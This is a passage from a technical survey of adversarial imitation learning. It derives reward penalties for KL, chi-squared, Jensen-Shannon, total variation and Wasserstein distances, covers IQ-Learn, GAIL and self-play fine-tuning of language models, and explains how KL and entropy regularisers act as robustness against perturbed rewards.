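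$$(-R)^{\ast}(-r') = \sum\mu_E\, f^{\ast}(-r'), \qquad c(r') = \sum\mu_E\,\big[f^{\ast}(-r') + r'\big].$$

The adversary's response to a given policy is $-f'(t)$, by the gradient rule. The penalty is an average over the expert's steps, so changing the reward for something the expert rarely does adds little to the penalty.

| Distance | Charge per expert step | Reply when $t = \mu/\mu_E$ |
|---|---|---|
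| $\mathrm{KL}(\mu,\mu_E)$ | $e^{-r'} - 1 + r'$ | $-\log t$ |
| Chi-squared | $r'^2/4$ | $2(1-t)$ |
| Jensen-Shannon | $r' - \log(2 - e^{-r'})$ | $\log\frac{1+t}{2t}$ |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_E,\mu)$ | $r' - \log(1+r')$ | $1/t - 1$ |
| Total variation | 0 if $r'$ is between $-B$ and $B$ | $B$ if $t<1$, $-B$ if $t>1$ |

(If the distance applies only to measures without negative entries, the chi-squared charge grows linearly above $r' = 2$ and the total variation charge grows linearly above $B$. No reply goes that high.)

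Husain and colleagues link the first row to adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a 2017 method by Fu, Luo and Levine. They link the general formula to f-MAX, which Ghasemipour and colleagues built for arbitrary f-divergences. Husain and colleagues also show that the penalty is increasing for every f-divergence, so the adversary always has an optimal reward under which all policies earn the same.

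The KL penalty is larger for negative rewards than for positive rewards of the same size. A reward of $-3$ on every expert step incurs a penalty of 16.1, while a reward of $+3$ incurs 2.05. The chi-squared penalty for $-3$ is only 2.25, so under that distance the adversary can assign much more negative rewards to expert steps for the same penalty.

### Chi-squared: IQ-Learn and LS-IQ

The chi-squared divergence is $\sum(\mu-\mu_E)^2/\mu_E$. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, charge the adversary $\alpha$ times the expert's average squared reward, which makes the distance $1/(4\alpha)$ times chi-squared. The table's row is the case $\alpha = 1/4$. (A later formula in the paper writes the coefficient as $1/(4\alpha)$ instead.)

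IQ-Learn removes the alternation between two players. It trains a single function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the discounted total that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, including an entropy bonus for later actions. This function determines both a policy, proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$ in each state, and a reward:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

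The policy is already the learner's best reply to $r_Q$ when the learner also earns the entropy bonus. Only the adversary's problem remains:

$$\max_Q\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}[r_Q] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V(s)] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}[r_Q^2]\Big\}.$$

The first two terms are the expert's return minus the learner's, with entropy counted in the learner's return, and the third is the regularisation penalty. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in $Q$, although in practice $Q$ is a neural network and the objective is not concave in its parameters.

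Given a single demonstration of a simulated humanoid walking, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, compared with the expert's 5,313. Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), scored 233 on the same task. On a hopping robot, the reward IQ-Learn learned had a correlation of 0.99 with the true one. That correlation would be surprising without the entropy bonus, because the worst-case reward for a realisable expert would be zero everywhere.

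*LS-IQ* (2023) takes its cue from IQ-Learn's practical implementation and charges for squared rewards on the learner's steps as well as the expert's. With equal weights and a coefficient $\eta$, the adversary maximises

$$\langle r',\mu_E\rangle - \langle r',\mu\rangle - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}[r'^2] + \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r'^2]\Big).$$

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, restate the solution for language models. Maximising pair by pair gives

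$$r' = \frac{1}{\eta}\cdot\frac{\mu_E-\mu}{\mu_E+\mu},$$

which always lies between $-1/\eta$ and $1/\eta$. The resulting distance is $1/\eta$ times the chi-squared divergence of the expert from an equal mixture of expert and learner, and it never exceeds $1/\eta$. Completing the square turns the adversary's task into least-squares regression with a target of $1/\eta$ on expert samples and $-1/\eta$ on learner samples.

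This penalty depends on the learner's policy, so it does not fit the form of Theorem 1. Because the learner can change the adversary's penalty, training it on $r'$ alone is not quite right. Differentiating the maximised objective with respect to $\mu$ shows that the correct reward for the learner is $r' + \tfrac{\eta}{2}r'^2$. This is also the adversary's response when we treat the mixture distance as an ordinary f-divergence. *LS-IQ* points out that IQ-Learn's policy update omits the squared term, and corrects this by learning an additional critic. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the squared term directly in the reward.

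Zhou and colleagues also show that the curvature of a quadratic penalty on the reward improves the statistical guarantee. With $N$ expert trajectories, $K$ practice episodes and a KL penalty on the policy, their algorithm's error shrinks like $1/N + 1/K$, whereas the usual error bounds for adversarial imitation with general function classes shrink only like $1/\sqrt{N} + 1/\sqrt{K}$. However, the error they bound is the duality gap of the regularised game at fixed penalty strengths, not the plain imitation gap. They also note that a quadratic penalty limits the size of rewards without making them smooth, so two nearly identical actions can still receive very different rewards.

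### Deriving GAIL

Ho and Ermon work with costs, which we write as $\kappa$, and with unnormalised occupancy measures $\rho = \mu/(1-\gamma)$. Inverse reinforcement learning with a convex regulariser $\psi$ selects the cost

$$\tilde\kappa \in \arg\max_\kappa\;\Big\{-\psi(\kappa) + \min_\pi\big(-H(\pi) + \langle\kappa,\rho_\pi\rangle\big) - \langle\kappa,\rho_E\rangle\Big\},$$

where $H$ is the policy's entropy. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy that minimises $-H(\pi) + \langle\tilde\kappa,\rho_\pi\rangle$. Their Proposition 3.2 states that this two-stage procedure has the same result as solving a single problem:

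$$\min_\pi\;\big\{-H(\pi) + \psi^{\ast}(\rho_\pi - \rho_E)\big\}.$$

The proof considers the function

$$L(\rho,\kappa) = -H(\rho) - \psi(\kappa) + \langle\kappa,\rho-\rho_E\rangle.$$

For a fixed $\rho$, maximising $L$ over $\kappa$ gives $-H(\rho) + \psi^{\ast}(\rho-\rho_E)$, by the definition of the conjugate. Solving the single problem gives the $\rho$ that minimises this maximum, while inverse reinforcement learning gives the $\kappa$ that maximises the minimum of $L$ over $\rho$. Since $L$ is convex in $\rho$ and concave in $\kappa$, and the set of occupancy measures is convex and compact, the two choices form a saddle point by a minimax theorem. The solution of the single problem therefore also minimises $L(\cdot,\tilde\kappa)$, which is the problem solved in the reinforcement learning stage. Negative entropy is strictly convex, so there is only one minimiser, and the two policies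 are the same.

That last step needs the entropy term. Without it, many policies can tie under $\tilde\kappa$, as they did earlier under the worst-case reward. Ho and Ermon set the entropy weight to zero in eight of their nine tasks, so for those tasks the proposition does not guarantee that reinforcement learning on the final cost would recover the imitator. Their algorithm does not need this guarantee, because it updates the cost throughout training.

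To convert to rewards, put $\kappa = -r'$ and $\rho = \mu/(1-\gamma)$. Then

$$(1-\gamma)\,\langle\kappa,\rho_\pi-\rho_E\rangle = \langle r',\mu_E\rangle - \langle r',\mu\rangle,$$

which is the imitation gap. Multiplying $L$ by $1-\gamma$ and leaving the entropy aside gives the gap minus a charge of $(1-\gamma)\,\psi(-r')$. *RIZE* (2025) likewise writes GAIL's game with rewards in place of costs.

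The regulariser remains to be chosen. If $\psi$ is constant, every reward is free and the learner must match the expert exactly. GAIL instead uses

$$\psi(\kappa) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[-\kappa - \log(1-e^{\kappa})\big]$$

when all costs are negative, and infinity otherwise. This is an average over the expert's data, so the factor $1-\gamma$ cancels. One state-action pair contributes to the adversary's objective

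$$(\mu-\mu_E)\,\kappa + \mu_E\big(\kappa + \log(1-e^{\kappa})\big) = \mu\,\kappa + \mu_E\log(1-e^{\kappa}).$$

Now write $d = e^{\kappa}$, a number between 0 and 1. The adversary's problem becomes

$$\max_d\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\log d] + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}[\log(1-d)]\Big\}.$$

This is the training objective of a classifier that estimates the probability $d(s,a)$ that a pair came from the learner. The discriminator is therefore the adversary, and fitting it is the adversary's move. The best classifier is $d = \mu/(\mu+\mu_E)$, and substituting it gives

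$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mu,\tfrac{\mu+\mu_E}{2}\Big) + \mathrm{KL}\Big(\mu_E,\tfrac{\mu+\mu_E}{2}\Big) - 2\log 2.$$

The two KL terms add up to the Jensen-Shannon divergence as Ho and Ermon define it (many authors define it as half this sum). The reward is $-\log d$. So that a perfect match has zero reward, we subtract the constant $\log 2$, which gives the reply in the table above.

Ho and Ermon show that any strictly decreasing convex classification loss, not just the logistic loss, yields a regulariser in the same way, and that the distance is then minus the lowest loss a classifier can achieve. The distance is therefore smaller when classification is harder.

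In practice, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) alternates one gradient step for the discriminator with one step for the policy, so the policy trains against an approximation of the worst-case reward. GAIL worked well on most of the tasks tested. With 80 short trajectories of a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert, while behavioural cloning reached about a seventh of the expert's score. Behavioural cloning needed less data than GAIL on Reacher, an arm-control task.

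### Fixed limits: total variation and Wasserstein

Total variation is both an f-divergence and an integral probability metric. The adversary may use any reward between $-B$ and $B$, and the distance is

$$B\sum_{s,a}\lvert\mu-\mu_E\rvert,$$

which is $2B$ times the usual total variation. Its penalty is minus the expert's return for a permitted reward and infinite otherwise. Because size costs nothing within the limit, the reply is always extreme. It stays at $B$ or $-B$ however close the learner comes to the expert, and it flips when the learner's share of a pair crosses the expert's. The chi-squared reply shrinks steadily to zero instead. This may be one reason why Garg and colleagues found total variation less effective than their other two distances, chi-squared and Wasserstein.

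The Wasserstein distance requires a choice of how far apart any two state-action pairs are. The adversary may then use any $L$-Lipschitz reward, meaning one that changes by at most $L$ per unit of that distance. The resulting distance between learner and expert is $L$ times the smallest average distance that the learner's probability must be moved to match the expert's. The penalty is again minus the expert's return for permitted rewards and infinite for others. Against a given policy, the adversary chooses a reward that rises at rate $L$ along the routes this movement would take.

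Husain and colleagues treat InfoGAIL, a GAIL variant that learns from visual demonstrations, as an instance of this game and describe $L$ as the adversary's budget. The penalty is not increasing here, so their result on the shape of the worst-case reward does not apply directly, but it does apply once an entropy term is added. Ho and Ermon's framework also includes metrics of this kind, such as those from early apprenticeship learning, which used linear reward classes.

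*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that a framework based only on f-divergences would exclude the Wasserstein distance. That distance had made training more reliable for generative adversarial networks, which learn to generate images by competing with a discriminator in the same way. But Garg and colleagues found their Wasserstein version harder to stabilise in complex environments and reported only chi-squared results there.

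### Two rewards under six distances

In an example with a single state and three actions, the expert chooses the actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the learner with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Reward P assigns 1 to the first action and 0 to the others, which gives an imitation gap of 0.2. Reward Q assigns $-5$ to the third action, which the expert never takes, and 0 to the others, which gives a gap of 0.5. For the Wasserstein distance, the actions lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line.

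| Distance | Charge for P | Charge for Q | Reply to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(\mu,\mu_E)$ | 0.258 | 0 | 0.336, −0.288, −∞ |
| Chi-squared | 0.175 | 0 | 0.571, −0.667, −∞ |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.357 | forbidden | 0.182, −0.134, −0.693 |
| Mixture, $\eta = 1$ | 0.600 | 1.250 | 0.167, −0.143, −1 |
| Total variation, $B = 1$ | 0 | forbidden | 1, −1, −1 |
| Wasserstein, $L = 1$ | 0 | forbidden | 0, −1, −2 |

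Subtracting the expert's return, which is 0.7 under P and 0 under Q, from each charge gives the adversary's penalty. Under KL, the penalty for reward P at full size is larger than the gap it creates. At half size, the gap is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.075, so the adversary benefits from using a scaled-down P. Total variation and Wasserstein impose no penalty on P at full size.

The Jensen-Shannon entry for Q changes if the adversary adds a suitable constant to every reward. Adding a constant leaves the gap unchanged but can change the charge. If the adversary raises all three rewards by 4.31, the third becomes $-0.69$, which is permitted, and the charge is 3.62. The adversary can therefore punish the third action severely, but only by raising the reward for everything the expert does and incurring this charge. No constant makes Q permissible under total variation or Wasserstein with these limits.

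### Where the expert never goes

Reward Q incurs no penalty under KL or chi-squared because both penalties are averages over the expert's steps, and the expert never takes the third action. The adversary could replace $-5$ with $-5{,}000$, or any lower number, and still incur no penalty. The learner's distance to the expert is therefore infinite if it ever takes that action, however rarely.

The general rule for f-divergences depends on the slope of $f$ at large $t$. Where $\mu_E = 0$, a reward costs nothing as long as it is no lower than minus this limiting slope, and any lower reward is forbidden. The slope grows without limit for KL and chi-squared. It levels off at $\log 2$ for Jensen-Shannon and at $B$ for total variation. For the mixture distance, LS-IQ's reply bottoms out at $-1/\eta$. (A formula in Li and colleagues' appendix sets it to zero wherever the expert's probability is zero,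 but the maximisation they carry out gives $-1/\eta$.)

KL and chi-squared relax exact matching only for state-action pairs that appear in the data, and still forbid all others. This is awkward when the demonstrations are few, because minimising a distance is supposed to relax that prohibition too. Any softening comes from the reward network rather than the penalty, because a continuous network cannot easily give an unseen action a very low reward without affecting the seen actions nearby.

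Limiting the punishment keeps the distance finite but can leave the learner with no indication of how to improve. If the learner and the expert have no state-action pair in common, the adversary's reply gives the same reward to everything the learner does, $-\log 2$ under Jensen-Shannon and $-B$ under total variation. By either measure, a learner that drives ten centimetres to the left of every recorded path is as far from the expert as one that drives into a field. Under Wasserstein, the reward falls with distance from what the expert did, so it distinguishes the two learners, but it is only as useful as the chosen measure of distance.

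The order of the arguments also matters. $\mathrm{KL}(\mu,\mu_E)$ is infinite when the learner does something the expert never does, but stays finite when the learner omits something the expert does. $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_E,\mu)$ reverses this. The adversary's reward is then $\mu_E/\mu - 1$, which equals $-1$ on pairs the expert never visits and has no upper limit on expert pairs that the learner neglects. A learner that minimises this divergence will cover everything in the demonstrations and may add behaviour of its own.

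The unlimited penalty of KL or chi-squared seems right when an unseen action could be disastrous and the data cover the safe options well. When data are sparse, this penalty rules out many harmless actions, so a limited penalty or a sensible measure of distance is better.

### Self-play fine-tuning as adversarial imitation

Li and colleagues apply this analysis to SPIN, a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024 for fine-tuning language models on example responses. In each round, the current model $\pi^k$ writes its own response $y'$ to every prompt $x$ in the dataset. Let $\Delta(y) = \log\pi(y|x) - \log\pi^k(y|x)$ be the amount by which a new model $\pi$ raises the log-probability of a response $y$. Training produces the new model by raising the objective

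$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y) - \Delta(y')]\big),$$

where $y$ is now the response from the dataset, $\sigma$ is an increasing function and $\beta$ sets the scale. The new model must make the dataset's responses more likely relative to the old model's. Li and colleagues treat a whole response as a single action, so the occupancy measure is simply the distribution of responses to each prompt.

SPIN appears to have no reward. To find it, suppose the learner maximises a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi^k$. The solution is proportional to $\pi^k e^{r/\beta}$, and solving for the reward gives

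$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Delta(y)$$

plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which Li and colleagues drop. The expression inside $\sigma$ is therefore the difference in reward between the dataset's response and the model's own. Raising it is the adversary's move, and the network that encodes the new reward is already the learner's reply to it. As in IQ-Learn, one function plays both parts.

Li and colleagues classify the methods by the function $\sigma$ and the limit on the reward. Their table also covers SPPO, INPO and iterative DPO, which learn from a model of people's preferences between responses.

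| Method | $\sigma$ | Limit on the reward | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, iterative DPO | logistic | a bound of any size | KL |
| Linear SPIN | identity | a bound of any size | Total variation |
| SPIF (their variant) | identity | squared reward, both sources | Mixture chi-squared |
| SPPO, INPO | identity | squared reward, both sources | Mixture chi-squared |
| GAIL | identity | logarithmic, as derived above | Jensen-Shannon |
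| IQ-Learn | identity | squared reward, expert only | Chi-squared |
| LS-IQ | identity | squared reward, both sources | Mixture chi-squared |

The first two rows are looser than the others. SPIN does not enforce a bound on the reward, so the total variation that linear SPIN minimises is multiplied by a factor of arbitrary size. The KL entry for SPIN comes from a proof by Li and colleagues rather than from a conjugate. They show that if each round finds the global optimum, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E,\pi^k)$ shrinks by a factor of at least $1 - 1/\beta$ per round. The proof requires $\beta \ge 1$, but they run their own variant with $\beta = 0.001$.

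That variant, SPIF, gives SPIN the LS-IQ charge. It regresses the implicit reward towards $1/\eta$ on the dataset's responses and $-1/\eta$ on the model's own, with $\eta = 2$ in the main experiments, and adds a term that discourages large changes between rounds. Li and colleagues trained three models on 50,000 examples from UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, and tested them on four benchmarks of knowledge and commonsense reasoning. SPACE is another refinement of SPIN. The average scores after three rounds are:

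| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.24 | 64.88 | 64.78 | 65.70 | 66.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.16 | 64.30 | 64.47 | 64.81 | 65.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.91 | 73.29 | 73.35 | 73.62 | 74.02 |

SPIF beats SPIN by 1.89, 1.06 and 0.67 points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, SPIF scored 88.55 to SPIN's 86.31 with Qwen3-4B, and 40.44 to 39.13 with Mistral-7B. The gains are consistent but small, and the larger Qwen model gains less than the smaller one.

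The term that discourages changes between rounds accounts for about a third of SPIF's advantage over SPIN on Qwen3-4B. Without it, SPIF's average falls to 66.04, which is still 1.26 points above SPIN. SPIF's training was also steadier. The size of its gradients mostly stayed between 10 and 100, while SPIN's started near $10^4$ and fell to about $10^{-4}$.

Li and colleagues explain the improvement with a bound on the duality gap that grows with the square of the largest reward. I find this only partly convincing, because the gap is measured in units of reward. Dividing every reward by ten makes the gap ten times smaller without bringing the model any closer to the data. Their test of $\eta$ is consistent with this doubt, since performance fell both when they loosened the limit on rewards to 2 and when they tightened it to 0.125. The bound also applies to an average over rounds, while the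 experiments evaluate the last model.

Over six rounds on Qwen3-4B, scores rose until the third and then levelled off. Li and colleagues expected this ceiling because the model is trained to imitate the dataset's responses. Once the model's responses have the same distribution as the dataset's, the imitation gap is zero under every reward, and there is nothing left for further rounds to correct.

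## What entropy and KL penalties on the policy add

Most imitation methods minimise a distance to the expert and also include a policy regulariser, which acts directly on the action probabilities. The regulariser is usually an entropy bonus or a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy $\pi_0$. In the game against the worst-case reward, this term gives the adversary a second way to change the reward the learner receives.

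### Why imitation objectives include a policy regulariser

One reason to add an entropy bonus is that it breaks the tie between policies under the worst-case reward, as Ho and Ermon's two-stage result requires. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) needed entropy for the same purpose when they reduced robust problems to regularised ones. They left open which other regularisers would work.

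A KL penalty also lets the designer keep the learned policy close to a reference policy that is already good. Bou and colleagues use the initial language model as the reference, and SPIN uses the model from the previous round. One reason to discourage large departures from the reference is that a learned reward is least reliable on behaviour unlike anything in its training data.

Eysenbach and Levine argue that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which maximises return plus entropy, hedges against variation in the reward. They are sceptical of three other reasons given for the entropy bonus in reinforcement learning generally. Many researchers credit entropy with better exploration, but a policy can be random without the bonus, and many papers switch the randomness off when they evaluate the policy. Others derive the bonus by treating control as probabilistic inference, but the usual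 objective is only a lower bound on the likelihood, and maximising the likelihood itself would produce a risk-seeking agent. A third common argument is that entropy makes the optimisation problem smoother, but this does not explain why solving a different problem should solve the original one.

### The perturbations that a KL penalty permits

Let $\mu(s)=\sum_a\mu(s,a)$ be the share of time that the learner spends in state $s$, and let $1/\beta$ be the strength of the penalty. The regularised objective is

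$$\langle r,\mu\rangle - \frac1\beta\sum_s\mu(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi_0(\cdot|s)\big).$$

Brekelmans and colleagues show that this equals the learner's lowest return when an adversary may subtract a perturbation $\Delta r$ from the reward, provided that in every state

$$\sum_a\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{\beta\Delta r(s,a)}\le 1.$$

The proof takes a few lines. In a single state, the learner loses $\sum_a\pi\,\Delta r$ on average, and we can split this loss into two parts:

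$$\sum_a\pi\,\Delta r = \frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)+\frac1\beta\sum_a\pi\log\frac{\pi_0e^{\beta\Delta r}}{\pi}.$$

Because the logarithm is concave, the last sum is at most $\log\sum_a\pi_0e^{\beta\Delta r}$, and the constraint makes that at most zero. So no permitted perturbation costs the learner more than its KL penalty. The adversary reaches this limit with

$$\Delta r(s,a) = \frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)},$$

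which satisfies the constraint exactly, since the $\pi_0$ cancels and the learner's probabilities sum to one. The adversary lowers the reward for actions that the learner takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises it for the others.

The robust set consists of all rewards $r-\Delta r$ that the constraint allows. The learner's return under each of these rewards is at least the value of its regularised objective. The set depends on $r$, $\pi_0$ and $\beta$ but not on the learner's policy, so the learner maximises its worst-case return over a fixed set of rewards.

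Each state has its own constraint, so the adversary cannot offset a reward cut in one state with an increase in another. It could if the KL penalty applied to whole occupancy measures, because the constraint would then be a single sum over all state-action pairs.

In an imitation objective the adversary also chooses $r$. Combining the distance from the previous sections with a KL penalty gives

$$-D(\mu,\mu_E)-\frac1\beta\sum_s\mu(s)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)=\inf_{r',\,\Delta r}\Big[\langle r'-\Delta r,\mu\rangle+(-R)^{\ast}(-r')\Big],$$

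where $R=-D(\cdot,\mu_E)$. The adversary incurs a penalty for its base reward $r'$, as before, and can then subtract any permitted $\Delta r$ at no further cost.

### An example with the expert as the reference

Suppose an expert chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. We use the expert as the reference policy, with $\beta=1$. The estimated reward is 0 for the first action and 1 for the second, so it is higher for the action the expert chooses less often.

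The best regularised policy is proportional to $\pi_0e^{\beta r}$. The weights are $0.9$ and $0.1e=0.272$. Dividing by their sum, $1.172$, gives the policy $(0.768, 0.232)$, which has a guaranteed return of $\log 1.172 = 0.159$. The table compares this policy with alternatives.

| Policy | Return under (0, 1) | KL to the expert | Guaranteed return | Worst permitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the expert | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0, 1 |
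| (0.768, 0.232) | 0.232 | 0.073 | 0.159 | 0.159, 0.159 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.500 | 0.511 | −0.011 | 0.588, −0.609 |
| Always the second action | 1.000 | 2.303 | −1.303 | no limit, −1.303 |

For the best policy, the perturbations are $\log(0.768/0.9)=-0.159$ and $\log(0.232/0.1)=0.841$. They satisfy the constraint, since $0.9e^{-0.159}+0.1e^{0.841}=0.768+0.232=1$. Subtracting them from the rewards gives $0+0.159$ and $1-0.841$, so both actions have a perturbed reward of 0.159.

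A learner that copies the expert incurs no KL penalty, so no permitted perturbation reduces its return below 0.1. If a learner always takes the second action, the adversary can cut that action's reward by nearly $\log 10 = 2.303$, provided it also raises the first action's reward enough. The learner gains nothing from that increase because it never takes the first action.

The limits differ because the expert does not take the two actions equally often. The adversary can cut the reward for the first action by at most $\log(1/0.9)=0.105$, however much it raises the other. With the expert as the reference, the policy therefore hedges mainly against the estimated reward being too high for actions the expert rarely takes. If the expert never takes an action, the adversary can cut the reward for that action without limit, as it could with $\mathrm{KL}(\mu,\mu_E)$.

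### The same calculation over many steps

In a longer task, an action also affects later rewards. Let $V(s)$ be the best regularised total reward from state $s$ onwards, let $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, and call $Q-V$ the advantage of the action. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that, for the optimal policy, the worst-case perturbation to the reward of each action the policy uses equals that action's advantage. Subtracting this perturbation from the reward leaves $V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, which is the form $r_V$ under which all policies earn the same expected total.

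In the first two-state example, each step in B gives a reward of 1. The reference policy is the example's expert, which stays or moves with equal probability in A and always stays in B. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy moves from A to B with probability 0.653, and $V(A)=0.733$.

| Pair | Original reward | Perturbation | Perturbed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | −0.366 | 0.366 |
| A, move | 0 | 0.267 | −0.267 |
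| B, stay | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that never leaves A now earns 0.366. An agent that moves to B immediately earns the same, because it spends half its discounted time on the move and half in B. The adversary doesn't need to change the reward in B, since the learner behaves exactly like the expert there.

### Other divergences

The same argument works for the α-divergences, a family that includes both directions of the KL divergence:

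$$D_\alpha(\pi_0,\pi)=\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\Big(1-\sum_a\pi_0^{1-\alpha}\pi^{\alpha}\Big).$$

It tends to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)$ as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0,\pi)$ as $\alpha$ approaches 0. At $\alpha=2$ it is half the chi-squared divergence.

The adversary may use a perturbation if $\sum_a q\,\Delta r\le\tfrac1\beta D_\alpha(\pi_0,q)$ for every set of action probabilities $q$. In words, no policy may lose more to the perturbation than its own penalty. For the KL divergence this reduces to the exponential constraint above. There is no such formula for a general α-divergence, so Brekelmans and colleagues trace the boundary of the set with a numerical solver. They do have a formula for the worst perturbation:

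$$\Delta r=\frac1\beta\left[\frac{(\pi/\pi_0)^{\alpha-1}-1}{\alpha-1}+(1-\alpha)\,D_\alpha(\pi_0,\pi)\right].$$

In the example with the expert as reference, the three divergences give these results:

| Penalty | Best policy | Its guaranteed return | Guarantee for always taking the second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0,\pi)$ | 0.684, 0.316 | 0.184 | −∞ |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)$ | 0.768, 0.232 | 0.159 | −1.303 |
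| Half chi-squared | 0.810, 0.190 | 0.145 | −3.500 |

The guarantees in this table can't be ranked by size, because each row covers a different set of rewards. In every row, the reward perturbation that is worst for the best policy gives both actions a reward equal to the guarantee.

That equality can fail if the best policy gives an action zero probability. In an example from Brekelmans and colleagues, the two actions have rewards 1.1 and 0.8, the reference is uniform, $\alpha$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 10. The best policy always takes the first action. The worst-case perturbation changes the rewards to 1.05 and 0.95, so the agent is not indifferent between the actions. This never happens with a $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)$ penalty and finite rewards, because the best policy then gives positive probability to every action that the reference takes.

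With an α-divergence between occupancy measures, the adversary's penalty at the worst-case reward varies with the learner's policy instead of being zero. If we turn that penalty into a constraint, the original reward may fall outside the robust set. This happens for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 whenever the learner differs from the reference. We can avoid it by continuing to penalise each reward, as the earlier sections did, instead of imposing a constraint.

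### Two places to put the entropy

We can interpret an objective with an entropy term in two ways, which attach different rewards to the same policy. If the entropy term belongs to the learner, the learner maximises return plus entropy, and its policy is soft-optimal for the reward, meaning optimal when entropy is counted as a bonus. If the term belongs to the adversary, the learner maximises return alone, and the adversary perturbs the reward so that the learner is indifferent between the actions it uses.

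A KL penalty allows an intermediate choice as well, because it consists of an entropy bonus and a term that is linear in the policy:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)=H(\pi)+\sum_a\pi\log\pi_0.$$

We can add the linear term $\log\pi_0$ to the reward and leave only the entropy as the learner's regulariser. In the example, the rewards become $0+\log 0.9=-0.105$ and $1+\log 0.1=-1.303$.

| What stays with the learner | Reward for the two actions | Best policy |
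|---|---|---|
| KL penalty to the expert | 0, 1 | only (0.768, 0.232) |
| Entropy bonus | −0.105, −1.303 | only (0.768, 0.232) |
| Nothing | 0.159, 0.159 | any |

Under the three rewards, respectively, the second action is better, the first is better, and the two are equal. So it makes little sense to ask which reward an imitator is maximising without saying where the entropy term is counted.

IQ-Learn keeps the entropy term in the learner's objective, as do methods based on maximum causal entropy, which is why its reward could correlate with the true one.

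### Which rewards the different analyses cover

The perturbation view began in 2014, when Ortega and Lee analysed a KL penalty in a problem with a single decision. Brekelmans and colleagues credit them with the indifference result. Ortega and Lee penalised the adversary for each perturbation but did not derive a robust set.

Eysenbach and Levine extended the idea to many steps in 2019, with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. They proved that the maximum-entropy objective equals the lowest return over all rewards of the form

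$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)-\log q(a|s),$$

where the adversary chooses the action probabilities $q$. With finitely many actions, $-\log q$ is never negative, so each of these rewards is at least as high as the original for every action. They acknowledge this caveat themselves, noting that the rewards in the set are individually easier than the original. If we add every reward that is higher still, the constraint is $\sum_ae^{\beta\Delta r}\le1$ with $\beta=1$, which has no reference policy in it.

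Entropy equals minus the KL divergence to a uniform policy plus a constant, the logarithm of the number of actions. The constant doesn't change the best policy, but it changes the reward that the objective guarantees. In Eysenbach and Levine's example, where two actions have rewards 2 and 1, the best policy is $(0.731, 0.269)$ with either penalty.

| | Entropy bonus | KL to the uniform policy |
|---|---|---|
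| Constraint on $\Delta r$ | $\sum e^{\Delta r}\le1$ | $\sum e^{\Delta r}\le2$ |
| Worst permitted reward | 2.313, 2.313 | 1.620, 1.620 |
| Guaranteed return | 2.313 | 1.620 |
| Is the original reward permitted? | No | Yes |
| Guaranteed return at twice the strength | 2.948 | 1.562 |

The policy earns 1.731 under the original reward. The entropy version can guarantee 2.313, more than any policy can earn under that reward, only because its guarantee doesn't cover the original reward. The KL version guarantees less, but over more rewards, including the original and some that are lower for one of the actions.

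Brekelmans and colleagues describe Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) as working in the opposite direction, starting from a set of rewards that the designer wants to guard against and deriving the regulariser from it. The set that Derman and colleagues associate with a KL penalty gives the reward for each action a separate lower bound, $r-\tfrac1\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$. (Brekelmans and colleagues print the interval for $\Delta r$ in the opposite direction, which would let the adversary lower rewards without limit.) For the best policy in the example with the expert, this set contains all rewards that are at least 0.159 for both actions. It excludes the original reward, which is 0 for the first action.

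| Analysis | Penalty | Permitted perturbations | Is the original reward included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega and Lee | KL, one decision | any, at a charge | yes, without charge |
| Eysenbach and Levine | entropy | $\sum e^{\beta\Delta r}\le1$ | no |
| Derman and colleagues | KL, among others | $\Delta r\le\tfrac1\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ for each action | only if $\pi=\pi_0$ |
| Brekelmans and colleagues | KL | $\sum\pi_0e^{\beta\Delta r}\le1$ | yes |

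With a KL penalty, Brekelmans and colleagues' set contains Derman and colleagues' set, because lowering any $\Delta r$ keeps the sum below 1. Both sets have the same worst reward, so they give the same guaranteed return.

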